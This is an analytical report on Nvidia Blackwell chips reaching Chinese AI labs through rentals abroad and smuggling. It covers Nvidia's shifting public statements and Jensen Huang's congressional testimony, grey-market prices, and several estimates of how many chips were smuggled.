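For example, DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 running at 35% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second would do about 346 trillion per second. At that rate, the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek disclosed would need about 54 days, very close to the time the company reported.

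The inputs are less certain for the newer models. DeepSeek disclosed how much data it used, but DePue had to estimate this for the other labs, according to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*. The best estimates for the five runs total 6,600 to 9,250 GPUs. SecurityLab gives higher figures, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and about 12,000 in all, and says that DePue considers the numbers unreliable. The estimates are still good enough to show that training on this scale would take hundreds or thousands of chips, far more than the 32 on China Telecom's network.

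### Renting Blackwell chips in Indonesia

The labs could have rented these chips abroad, as the Shanghai start-up INF Tech did, without having any in China. The Wall Street Journal traced INF Tech's deal, and *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) summarises the newspaper's findings.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a company in California that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks, containing 2,304 GPUs, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, or roughly $43,000 per GPU. Before Indosat committed to the purchase, Aivres had found it a customer, INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health. By October 2025 the racks were in a data centre in Jakarta.

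Lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Indosat was not a Chinese company, the racks stayed in the country Aivres had sold them to, and INF Tech only used them over the internet. None of the parties to the rental was on the US trade blacklist. The Biden administration had written a rule that would have prevented such a deal, but the Trump administration did not put it into effect.

Some details still worried critics. Aivres is reportedly part-owned by Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government has blacklisted for working with the Chinese military. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and university representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had vetted its partners before they received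 the chips. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers had to meet the same regulations.

An investigator who knew only about the sale could not tell this deal from the purchases by "Company-1" in the New York smuggling case. In both, a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered American servers to meet Chinese demand. The legal difference is that Indosat kept the machines, while Company-1 allegedly had them repacked and sent to China.

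The INF Tech cluster was also about the right size to train a leading model. Its 2,304 GPUs fall within the best estimate for Kimi K3, and their type matches K3's pattern. There is no evidence that Moonshot used these racks, but the deal shows that a Chinese company could lawfully rent enough Blackwell chips for such a run at a single site. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of a much larger project in Malaysia, where about 36,000 Blackwell chips are being installed for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is roughly four times what all five training runs would have needed.

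### What US law now says about rental

The investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (10 November 2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." Nine days later, the Commerce Department's rule on remote access, which set a limit of 12 million TPP per data centre, made his statement out of date.

The racks in Jakarta have at least 83 million TPP, about seven times the limit. If Indosat tried to buy them for INF Tech today, the sale would need a licence. If the existing racks still serve Chinese customers on that scale, they would fall under the 90-day transition period, which ends in mid-February 2027.

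The limit corresponds to about 330 B200s or 220 B300s. Every best estimate in the table of models is higher, so a lab could no longer rent a new cluster as large as any of those estimates from one foreign data centre unless someone obtained a licence. It could still rent smaller amounts from several data centres, but chips that are far apart exchange data slowly, which makes it hard to use them for a single training run.

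Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans because of the rule, according to *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also said that tighter restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term. These warnings are indirect evidence that renting chips abroad has been important, because a rule against it would matter little to companies that had all the smuggled chips they needed. But neither Tencent nor Alibaba is among the four companies with Blackwell patterns in their models.

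### Where the chips stood

All six models came out before the new rule took effect, so whether anyone broke US export law depends mainly on whether the chips were in China or rented abroad. The pattern in the weights would be the same either way.

Other accounts describe different ways that Chinese labs obtained chips. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment on that report, according to China Money Network, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched". Both responses predate DePue's study by almost a year. The study makes it harder to deny that DeepSeek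 used Blackwell chips, but it does not weaken Nvidia's reasons for doubting the smuggling account.

The type of machine is only weak evidence of where the chips are. Four of the six models match the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mainly sells in racks that are hard to move secretly. This may suggest that those models used a data centre abroad, but at least one GB300 rack has apparently reached Shanghai.

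DePue's evidence is stronger than Lava's on how the chips were used. The four servers on China Telecom's network could have been test machines that did little work, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot apparently relied on Blackwell for their most important models. But DePue's evidence is less useful for starting an investigation, because every B200 and B300 produces the same 148-SM pattern. The weights contain no unique identifiers like those in Lava's data, so no one can use them to find the invoice for a particular chip.

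## What Nvidia has said about smuggling

Nvidia and its partners have the invoices that could show who first bought a particular chip. They also handle warranty claims and requests for technical help, so Nvidia probably knows more than any reporter or security firm about where its products end up. But it has reasons to play down smuggling. It earns the same from a chip whether or not someone later takes it to China, and each new report of smuggling makes Congress more likely to restrict its sales. An admission by Nvidia that chips were smuggled is therefore much better evidence than a denial.

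### The denials of 2025

In May 2025 Nvidia was publicly arguing about export controls with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and had its own interest in them, since it needs a steady supply of chips and competes with Chinese labs. It cited two customs cases, which TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) describes. In one, Hong Kong officers arrested two people over 70 high-end graphics cards hidden with 617 pounds of lobsters. In the other, officers caught a woman entering China with 202 Intel processors under a fake pregnancy belly.

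Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smugglers hiding bulky, delicate electronics in such ways. Both cases were real, and customs authorities had released photographs. Nvidia was partly right, since Intel processors are not GPUs and an eight-GPU server is too large to hide under clothing. But it had responded to Anthropic's weakest examples. Anthropic had also warned of "sophisticated smuggling operations" involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, according to PC Gamer, and Nvidia's reply did not address that warning.

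Jensen Huang went further on 17 May, telling Bloomberg in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, a rack of 72 GPUs, weighs nearly two tons and so couldn't be carried off in a backpack. He also said Nvidia's customers knew that diversion was forbidden and wanted to keep buying, "so they monitor themselves very carefully".

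Neither reason is strong. Freight companies move two-ton loads every day, and false papers matter more to a smuggler than the size of the product. The rack that Gigabyte sold to a Malaysian customer apparently reached Shanghai within about a year. The weight argument also doesn't apply to ordinary eight-GPU servers, which were the main product in most of the known cases. Self-monitoring may work for an established cloud company that needs next year's chips, but a front company set up to divert servers doesn't have that incentive.

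By then there was also evidence of diversion, though not proof. Droulers mentions an investigation in Singapore in the same article. A month later, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted six news outlets that had independently reported large-scale smuggling. One smuggler had reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. If the New York prosecutors are right, at least $510 million worth of Supermicro servers left for China between late April and mid-May 2025, almost exactly when Nvidia was issuing these denials. Huang may well not have known about those shipments.

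That summer, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved $1 billion of Nvidia's chips to China in three months. Nvidia again said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer. The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia had taken part in the smuggling or known about it. An Nvidia spokesperson added that the company supports only authorised products. DIGITIMES noted that the spokesperson did not directly address the size of the black market.

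In December 2025 Nvidia said the smuggling described in the report about DeepSeek "seems far-fetched". Three months later, prosecutors in New York described a different but at least equally elaborate scheme, which involved the warehouse of dummy servers.

### The "dead end" argument

By the summer of 2026 Nvidia was making a new argument, that smuggled chips are of little use. At a session after the company's annual meeting on 24 June, a shareholder asked whether it worried about products reaching restricted buyers through unauthorised channels. Huang replied, "Trying to cobble together data centers with some smuggled products is a dead end," according to the Taiwanese broadcaster FTV News (2026). He said that advanced data centres are integrated systems that need trusted hardware, software, networking and continuing support. Smugglers cannot get that support or repairs from Nvidia, according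 to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia can certainly refuse to help the owner of a smuggled server. Whether the server then becomes useless is a technical question, and the answer differs from one kind of help to another:

| What the owner needs | Without Nvidia's help |
|---|---|
| Drivers, and CUDA, the platform for programs that run on Nvidia GPUs | Free to download |
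| AI software such as PyTorch | Free and open-source |
| Monitoring of temperature, load and faults | Free, through DCGM Exporter among other tools |
| Updates to firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware | Harder to get, since many come through the server maker or a customer account |
| Repairs to boards, fans and power parts | Available from Chinese repair firms |
| Replacement of a dead GPU | Only by finding another one on the grey market |
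| Warranty and visits from Nvidia's engineers | Unavailable |

Huang's case is weakest on software. Nvidia's download terms forbid use that breaches export law, but an operator can start an ordinary GPU server and train a model on it without Nvidia's permission. Some paid products require a licence, such as the software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines, but a company can train and run models without them. Lava found the 32 B300s because somebody had installed Nvidia's free monitoring tool on the servers. If those servers are in China, their operator got at least that piece of Nvidia's software to work there.

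Repairs are a more serious obstacle, though not an insurmountable one. In July 2025 Reuters reported that one repair business in Shenzhen was handling up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 8% of the chips in a year. At that rate, a cluster of 2,500 chips would have about 200 such faults a year, and Lava's 32 chips would have two or three. A restart would fix some of these faults. A business that repairs 500 chips a month could look after many 2,500-chip clusters if it can repair Blackwell chips as well as older ones.

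A repair shop can replace a blown power component on a B300's board, but not a failed memory stack, because the memory is sealed in the same package as the processor. The owner then has to buy another GPU at grey-market prices or run the server with seven GPUs. A firmware bug may be worse, because it affects all the servers at once and a local engineer can't rewrite the code. Such bugs matter more for a new chip like the B300 than for the H100, whose early faults Nvidia has had years to correct.

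Huang's argument is strongest for the full racks he had in mind. In a GB300 NVL72, one coolant leak or bad connection can stop far more chips than a fault in an eight-GPU server would, and few engineers outside Nvidia and the manufacturers have experience with these racks. A Shanghai bank still accepted one as security for a $14 million loan, which suggests that the bank expected it to have some value, but doesn't suggest that anyone had got it running. Networking equipment also seems to be obtainable, since the inventory of the same Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 Nvidia network cards.

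So "dead end" is an exaggeration. Without Nvidia's support, a smuggled data centre is more expensive and less reliable, which is a bigger handicap for a training run on thousands of chips than for a company that rents out single servers. If the machines were useless, buyers would presumably have found out by now. Yet Taiwanese prosecutors describe a group that was still supplying B300s to Chinese customers long after those customers could have learned this from the H100 trade.

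### The "drop in the bucket" remark

The phrase "a drop in the bucket" comes from the headline of a Tom's Hardware article of 23 October 2026 about the chips on China Telecom's network. The headline attributes the phrase to Nvidia but gives no spokesperson, date or audience. Only those words are in quotation marks, and the statement that smuggling "remains a non-factor" is the website's paraphrase.

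Nvidia may have made the remark in reply to Lava's finding, which appears next to it in the headline. But the summary of Liu's original report contains no comment from Nvidia, and the website could have taken the remark from an earlier statement about smuggling in general. The word "remains" slightly suggests that it did, so the remark is best treated as Nvidia's general position in October 2026. In it, Nvidia does not dispute that Lava saw 32 B300s or offer an innocent explanation for them.

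It is also unclear what Nvidia was comparing smuggling with. Smuggling could be a very large business and still be small compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales. It would be a much bolder claim that smuggling is small compared with the computing power available to Chinese companies, which the export controls are meant to limit, and that claim could be wrong even if the first is right.

In either sense of the remark, Nvidia concedes that some smuggling takes place, which is very different from saying there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". TechSpot's December headline described Huang as "finally" admitting the smuggling. That is accurate for his sworn testimony, but the company had made its concession at least five weeks before he went to Congress.

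### Huang before Congress

By December, Huang was in a much weaker position to refuse an invitation to testify than he had been in June 2026, when he declined to appear at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, responded in June that "the American people deserve answers in a public forum", according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026).

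He had lost the post of chief executive on 12 November, according to Dennis's news site, amid the scandal over his affair with Megaspeed founder Alice Huang. *Never mind the affair. The real NVIDIA scandal is about illegal GPUs* (Laidlaw, 2026) describes that scandal. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he got the post back on 23 November, with President Trump publicly supporting him and Vice President JD Vance offering to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

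On 1 December members of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for about 11 hours. Public accounts of the session come mostly from the members, who had their own positions to promote. TechSpot reports that Huang said in his opening remarks that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". Later in the day he accepted that smugglers had taken some Nvidia chips to China, but did not say whether Megaspeed was involved. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", unlike in his earlier statements. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's China committee, said Huang had dropped his argument that smuggling was "fake news" and had softened his stance on bills to combat smuggling.

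At the public Senate hearing two days later, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked about smuggling. Huang answered, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres and clouds. He called this supply chain "complicated and vast", with "sources of leakages" along it, according to The News International's *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang* (2026).

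This is the most valuable statement Nvidia has made on the subject. Huang was under oath, he used the present tense, and the admission hurt his company's case against new controls, so it is strong evidence that smuggling is happening. But it is almost no evidence of how much smuggling there is, because he gave no number in that answer and did not say which chips he meant.

Huang worded his denials more carefully. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had "not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them to China and would not do so. That statement depends on both his belief and the company's. It also concerns Nvidia's customers, which in many cases are server makers such as Supermicro or Gigabyte, while the company that diverts the machines is one or two sales further down the supply chain.

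Export law also treats a seller as knowing about a violation if it deliberately avoided finding out. An honest belief that a customer was genuine would protect Nvidia only if it had not ignored clear warnings. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator therefore demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. Those letters would be better evidence than anything Huang could say about what he believed.

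Huang's position on Megaspeed shifted slightly between the two hearings. On Tuesday he said that, as far as he knew, the company had not diverted chips. In Thursday's written statement he used the past tense, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and added that recent reports raised more questions and that Nvidia was investigating. By then the Commerce Department had blacklisted Megaspeed, and five days later the New York prosecutors alleged that some of the Supermicro servers were meant for it. These events make Huang's belief look poorly informed, though they don't prove that he misstated it.

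Later imports also cast doubt on an earlier assurance from Nvidia about Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at the company as she claimed and that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off in 2025. Bloomberg then found the $787m of imports. Nvidia may have stopped its own dealings with Megaspeed while server makers kept supplying it, or Megaspeed may have received machines it had ordered earlier. In either case, the cut-off had much less effect than the official might have assumed.

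The senators were hostile from the start. Scott said the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it" and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors, and perhaps to regulators. According to Mollman and Feldman, Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Her colleague Pete Ricketts questioned his credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors.

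Huang replied, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). His May 2025 statement is hard to defend as truthful. He said there was no evidence of any diversion, at a time when Singapore was investigating exactly that. He did not limit the claim to what he had seen or to what Nvidia had found in its own records. He may have meant "proof" when he said "evidence", which would make the statement careless rather than dishonest. A contradiction between two public statements is not enough to show that he lied. Warren would need internal Nvidia documents showing that he knew better.

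Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had complained after Tuesday's session that Huang kept answering "I do not recall" or "I don't know". Huang may have been evasive, or just cautious, as witnesses with lawyers usually are, but his answers meant that the 11 hours produced few facts about the trade itself.

Both hearings covered Huang's private life, which has little bearing on where any server went, except for the question of whether Alice Huang gained something from Nvidia through the relationship. Huang said he never gave her confidential information. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that she had asked Huang for a government-relations job in China but did not get one, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026).

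The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls on chip exports.

### Nvidia's checks on its buyers

On 2 October 2026, three weeks before the "drop in the bucket" headline, Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that US officials had highlighted gaps in Nvidia's checks on who its buyers are and what they will do with the chips.

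The known cases show where such gaps might be. Nvidia took only four days to approve Megaspeed, and both Aperia and Century Litong were Nvidia cloud partners. A company's partner status seems to have given Nvidia little information about where the machines would go.

In June 2026 Marcio Aguiar, Nvidia's head of Latin America, described how the company checks buyers. He said that companies appear in countries where Nvidia has never done business and ask for large quantities. He said he tells them, "Where is the data centre? I need the documentation," and that Nvidia does not sell if the answers fall short (Patrick, 2026, *Nvidia denies Latin America role in China chip smuggling*). Aguiar was denying that his region was a route to China, but his account also confirms that would-be smugglers, or buyers who look like them, approach Nvidia directly.

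Questions like Aguiar's will stop a clumsy buyer, but they would not necessarily have stopped the groups in the Taiwan and New York cases, which allegedly had false papers or dummy servers ready to show. Checks before a sale also can't establish where the machines will be a year later. To find that out, someone has to inspect the machines after the sale and compare their serial numbers or GPU identifiers with the original order.

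Customers' ownership is another weak point. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one customer that is a "preferred partner" of Nvidia and another that changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. The second description fits Aivres, the server maker in the INF Tech deal, which is reportedly part-owned by the blacklisted company Inspur. A sale within California is not an export, so it generally needs no licence even if the buyer has a Chinese parent. But a compliance team that wanted to know where its chips were going would surely scrutinise such a buyer more than most.

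Nvidia has also tried to place responsibility on companies further down the supply chain. Techstrong.it reported that Huang urged Supermicro in 2026 to tighten its export compliance after the New York charges. If prosecutors are right, Supermicro's staff were seriously at fault, but Taiwanese prosecutors also accuse a manager at Nvidia's local unit of authorising the release of the B300s. If he did, someone at Nvidia knew about at least one diversion while it was happening. The breach of trust charge is consistent with an employee deceiving the company, so it doesn't show that his superiors knew.

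Huang answered the criticism in his written testimony by pointing to a global team that evaluates sales and looks for warning signs. He listed changes: a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia has also introduced software called Fleet Intelligence, which it says will help detect smuggling. But Huang argued that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the government.

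He is right that Nvidia cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or obtain a dealer's bank records. But Nvidia decides whom to approve as a partner, how often its staff revisit a customer, and whether to supply server makers that sell to buyers Nvidia has dropped. Several of the failures described above involve those decisions, which Nvidia could have made differently without help from Washington.

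## Prices, total volume and the "drop in the bucket" claim

In November 2026, dealers in Shenzhen quoted Joshua Yang of the Washington Post $3 million to $3.4 million for a B300 server with eight GPUs, five to six times the estimated American price of $500,000 to $600,000. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) says a buyer only has to ask the right person. Yang could not authenticate the goods, so the quotes show only what sellers ask, and don't prove that they have the chips or that anyone pays that much.

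At $3 million a server, the 32 chips that Lava saw on China Telecom's network would be worth about $12 million, compared with $2.0 million to $2.4 million at American prices. Their owner probably paid less than $12 million, because one vendor told the Post that a server had cost $2 million two months earlier, and the chips were probably running by the spring.

### What the premium shows

A dealer who buys a server for $550,000 and sells it for $3.2 million has more than $2.6 million to cover freight, false papers, bribes and the risk of prison. If anyone could do this, rival dealers would bring in more servers and undercut one another until the Shenzhen price was close to the American price plus those costs. A markup this large therefore means that something keeps most would-be suppliers out, probably the export ban. But some sellers must be getting through, because buyers would give up if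 no servers ever arrived. The premium is evidence of both leakage and enforcement, but it can't be used to estimate how many servers arrive, because the price also depends on how many buyers there are.

The premium used to be much smaller. Epoch AI puts resale prices in 2024 and 2025 at roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the server makers charged. One broker reportedly resold $180 million worth of servers for $230 million, a markup of only 28%. Distributors cited in ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips* said in 2025 that an eight-GPU Blackwell server could sell for over $600,000 in China. In September 2024, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Smuggled chips were apparently easy to get in those years, so a large stock could have built up before prices rose.

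Supply tightened in 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that by June, after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000. Some buyers turned to gaming cards instead.

The November rule on remote access seems to have raised prices inside China and lowered them elsewhere. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and that rental prices have dipped. Chinese companies that can no longer rent abroad have to look for chips at home, which may explain part of the rise in Shenzhen. The rule has also made smuggling more tempting, since anyone who got 1,000 of those unwanted B300s into China would take in about $330 million more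 than they cost at American prices.

The $14 million loan against a GB300 rack in Shanghai gives some support to the quotes. The loan was more than three times what such a rack cost abroad, so a bank that expected to get its money back apparently valued these chips far above the American price. At $3 million for eight GPUs, the rack's 72 GPUs would be worth $27 million, and a loan of about half that would be ordinary. At the earlier price of $2 million for eight, the loan would be 78% of the value. This comparison is rough because GPUs in a rack may sell at a different price from GPUs in a server.

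Few companies could profit by renting out chips bought at such a price. A buyer who paid $3.2 million for a server would need to charge about $15 per GPU-hour, over three years of constant use, just to recover that price, compared with $2.60 for an American buyer who paid $550,000. The Shenzhen price makes sense mainly for customers who need the chips inside China, for example because their data cannot leave the country or no foreign cloud provider would accept them as customers. One Shenzhen vendor told the Post that he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

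### A billion dollars in three months

The best-known figure for the trade, now more than a year old, comes from *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025). This Financial Times analysis found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had gone to China in the three months after Washington tightened controls in the spring of 2025. One dealer, which Epoch AI identifies as Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million of that. The analysis used dozens of sales contracts and company filings, and interviews with people with direct knowledge of the deals.

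To compare this with other estimates, we have to convert the dollars into chips and the chips into H100-equivalents. By the 8-bit measure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H200 counts as 1 H100-equivalent, an A100 as about 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. A B200 or B300 in an eight-GPU server counts as about 2.3, and the slightly faster versions in racks count as 2.5. Researchers often use 2.5 for all Blackwell chips.

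Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, 55% of them B200s:

13,200 B200s × 2.5 + 10,800 older chips × 1 ≈ 44,000 H100-equivalents

This implies an average of $42,000 per chip, which looks low for smuggled Blackwells. At ARPU's $600,000 per server, each B200 cost $75,000. If the older chips cost $40,000 each, $1 billion would buy only about 17,000 chips, or 31,000 H100-equivalents. But the newspaper's figure was a minimum.

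### Estimates built from known cases

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a plausible value for each unknown and records the resulting totals. They modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server makers and send part of what they buy to China.

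The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, close to one Chinese start-up founder's figure for the whole country. The researchers called the listings patchy and likely unreliable. Several dealers may advertise the same servers, and some may not yet have the servers they advertise.

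The total in H100-equivalents depends on which chips were smuggled. CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which would make its total roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats all of them as H100s or H200s and so gets 140,000 from the same estimate.

A more recent estimate from Epoch AI, dated April 2026, covers 2024 and 2025 together. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on sales inside China.

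The calculation of diverted chips can be roughly reproduced by hand:

1. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents: 141,000 in the Supermicro case, 111,000 that seemed to be missing at Megaspeed, and 30,000 in ten smaller cases.
2. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 191,000.
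3. Some allegations are probably false or exaggerated. At 80% accuracy, 153,000 remain.
4. Most smuggling probably goes undetected. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of it, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000.

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the last step, which depends on the detection rate. The hand calculation gives 190,000 if that rate is 80% and 1.5 million if it is 10%, and these two figures almost exactly match the published range for this half of the model. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It reasoned that chip smuggling is easier to detect than many illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This reasoning is sensible, but the 25% figure is a judgement because nobody has measured the detection rate.

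Epoch AI also seems to overestimate how many chips were in the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. It counts 80,000, or about $31,000 per chip, and assumes that half were B200s. Indosat paid $43,000 for each Blackwell GPU and about $35,000 for each older one. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy around 64,000 chips in the same mix.

The Megaspeed figure is the other doubtful input. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but has not said how many chips it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right, the Megaspeed entry falls to zero and the hand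 calculation gives about 430,000 instead of 610,000, a reduction of less than a third.

Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, describes contrary evidence from the Supermicro case. The Bangkok company OBON reportedly received the $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts, so it is hard to believe that OBON kept most of the servers running there.

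Epoch AI estimated sales inside China as CNAS had, by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips, and Epoch AI then adjusted for the share, perhaps 18%, that never passes through a dealer. A few very large dealers would raise the total. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together.

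Averaging the two simulations gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either range alone. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider, because the narrowing is fully justified only if the simulations' errors are independent. Both depend on the same investigative reporting, and several cases appear in both sets of evidence.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS model to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. The Supermicro indictment alone raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is higher, at 480,000, mainly because Epoch assumes that about half of that year's chips were Blackwells.

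### Estimates from trade statistics

Customs data provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not rely on detected cases. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but less reason to hide the servers from Chinese officials, since Chinese law does not ban the chips. At about $40,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 80,000 chips, a sixth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled through all routes. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as goods that passed through a Malaysian free-trade zone without counting as exports.

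The highest estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). The firm finds that far more GPUs leave factories than are installed in data centres outside China. This method attributes to China every chip the firm cannot find elsewhere, including any in warehouses or in data centres it doesn't know about. The firm also sells the data behind the figure, and the public cannot check most of it.

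A figure in gigawatts can mean very different numbers of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* allows one kilowatt for each GPU, but a B300 server draws about 15 kilowatts, or 1.9 for each of its eight GPUs. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 800,000 B300s, equal to 1.8 million H100s. If all the chips were H100s, it would run about 1.2 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide at over 10 gigawatts, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would run up to 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

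SemiAnalysis's public evidence is more modest. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there, mostly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. Prices are a more useful clue. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

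At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would equal 220,000 H100s if all were Hoppers and about 500,000 if all were Blackwells. Added to Epoch AI's total for the previous two years, this gives between 880,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which only just reaches the bottom of the range implied by 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis believes that many more chips reach China from the United States itself, but has not published figures for that route.

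| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, converted by Epoch AI | Three months of 2025 | 24,000 | 44,000 | A minimum |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to late 2026 | 800,000–1.2 million | 1.2–2.2 million | Depends on the chips |

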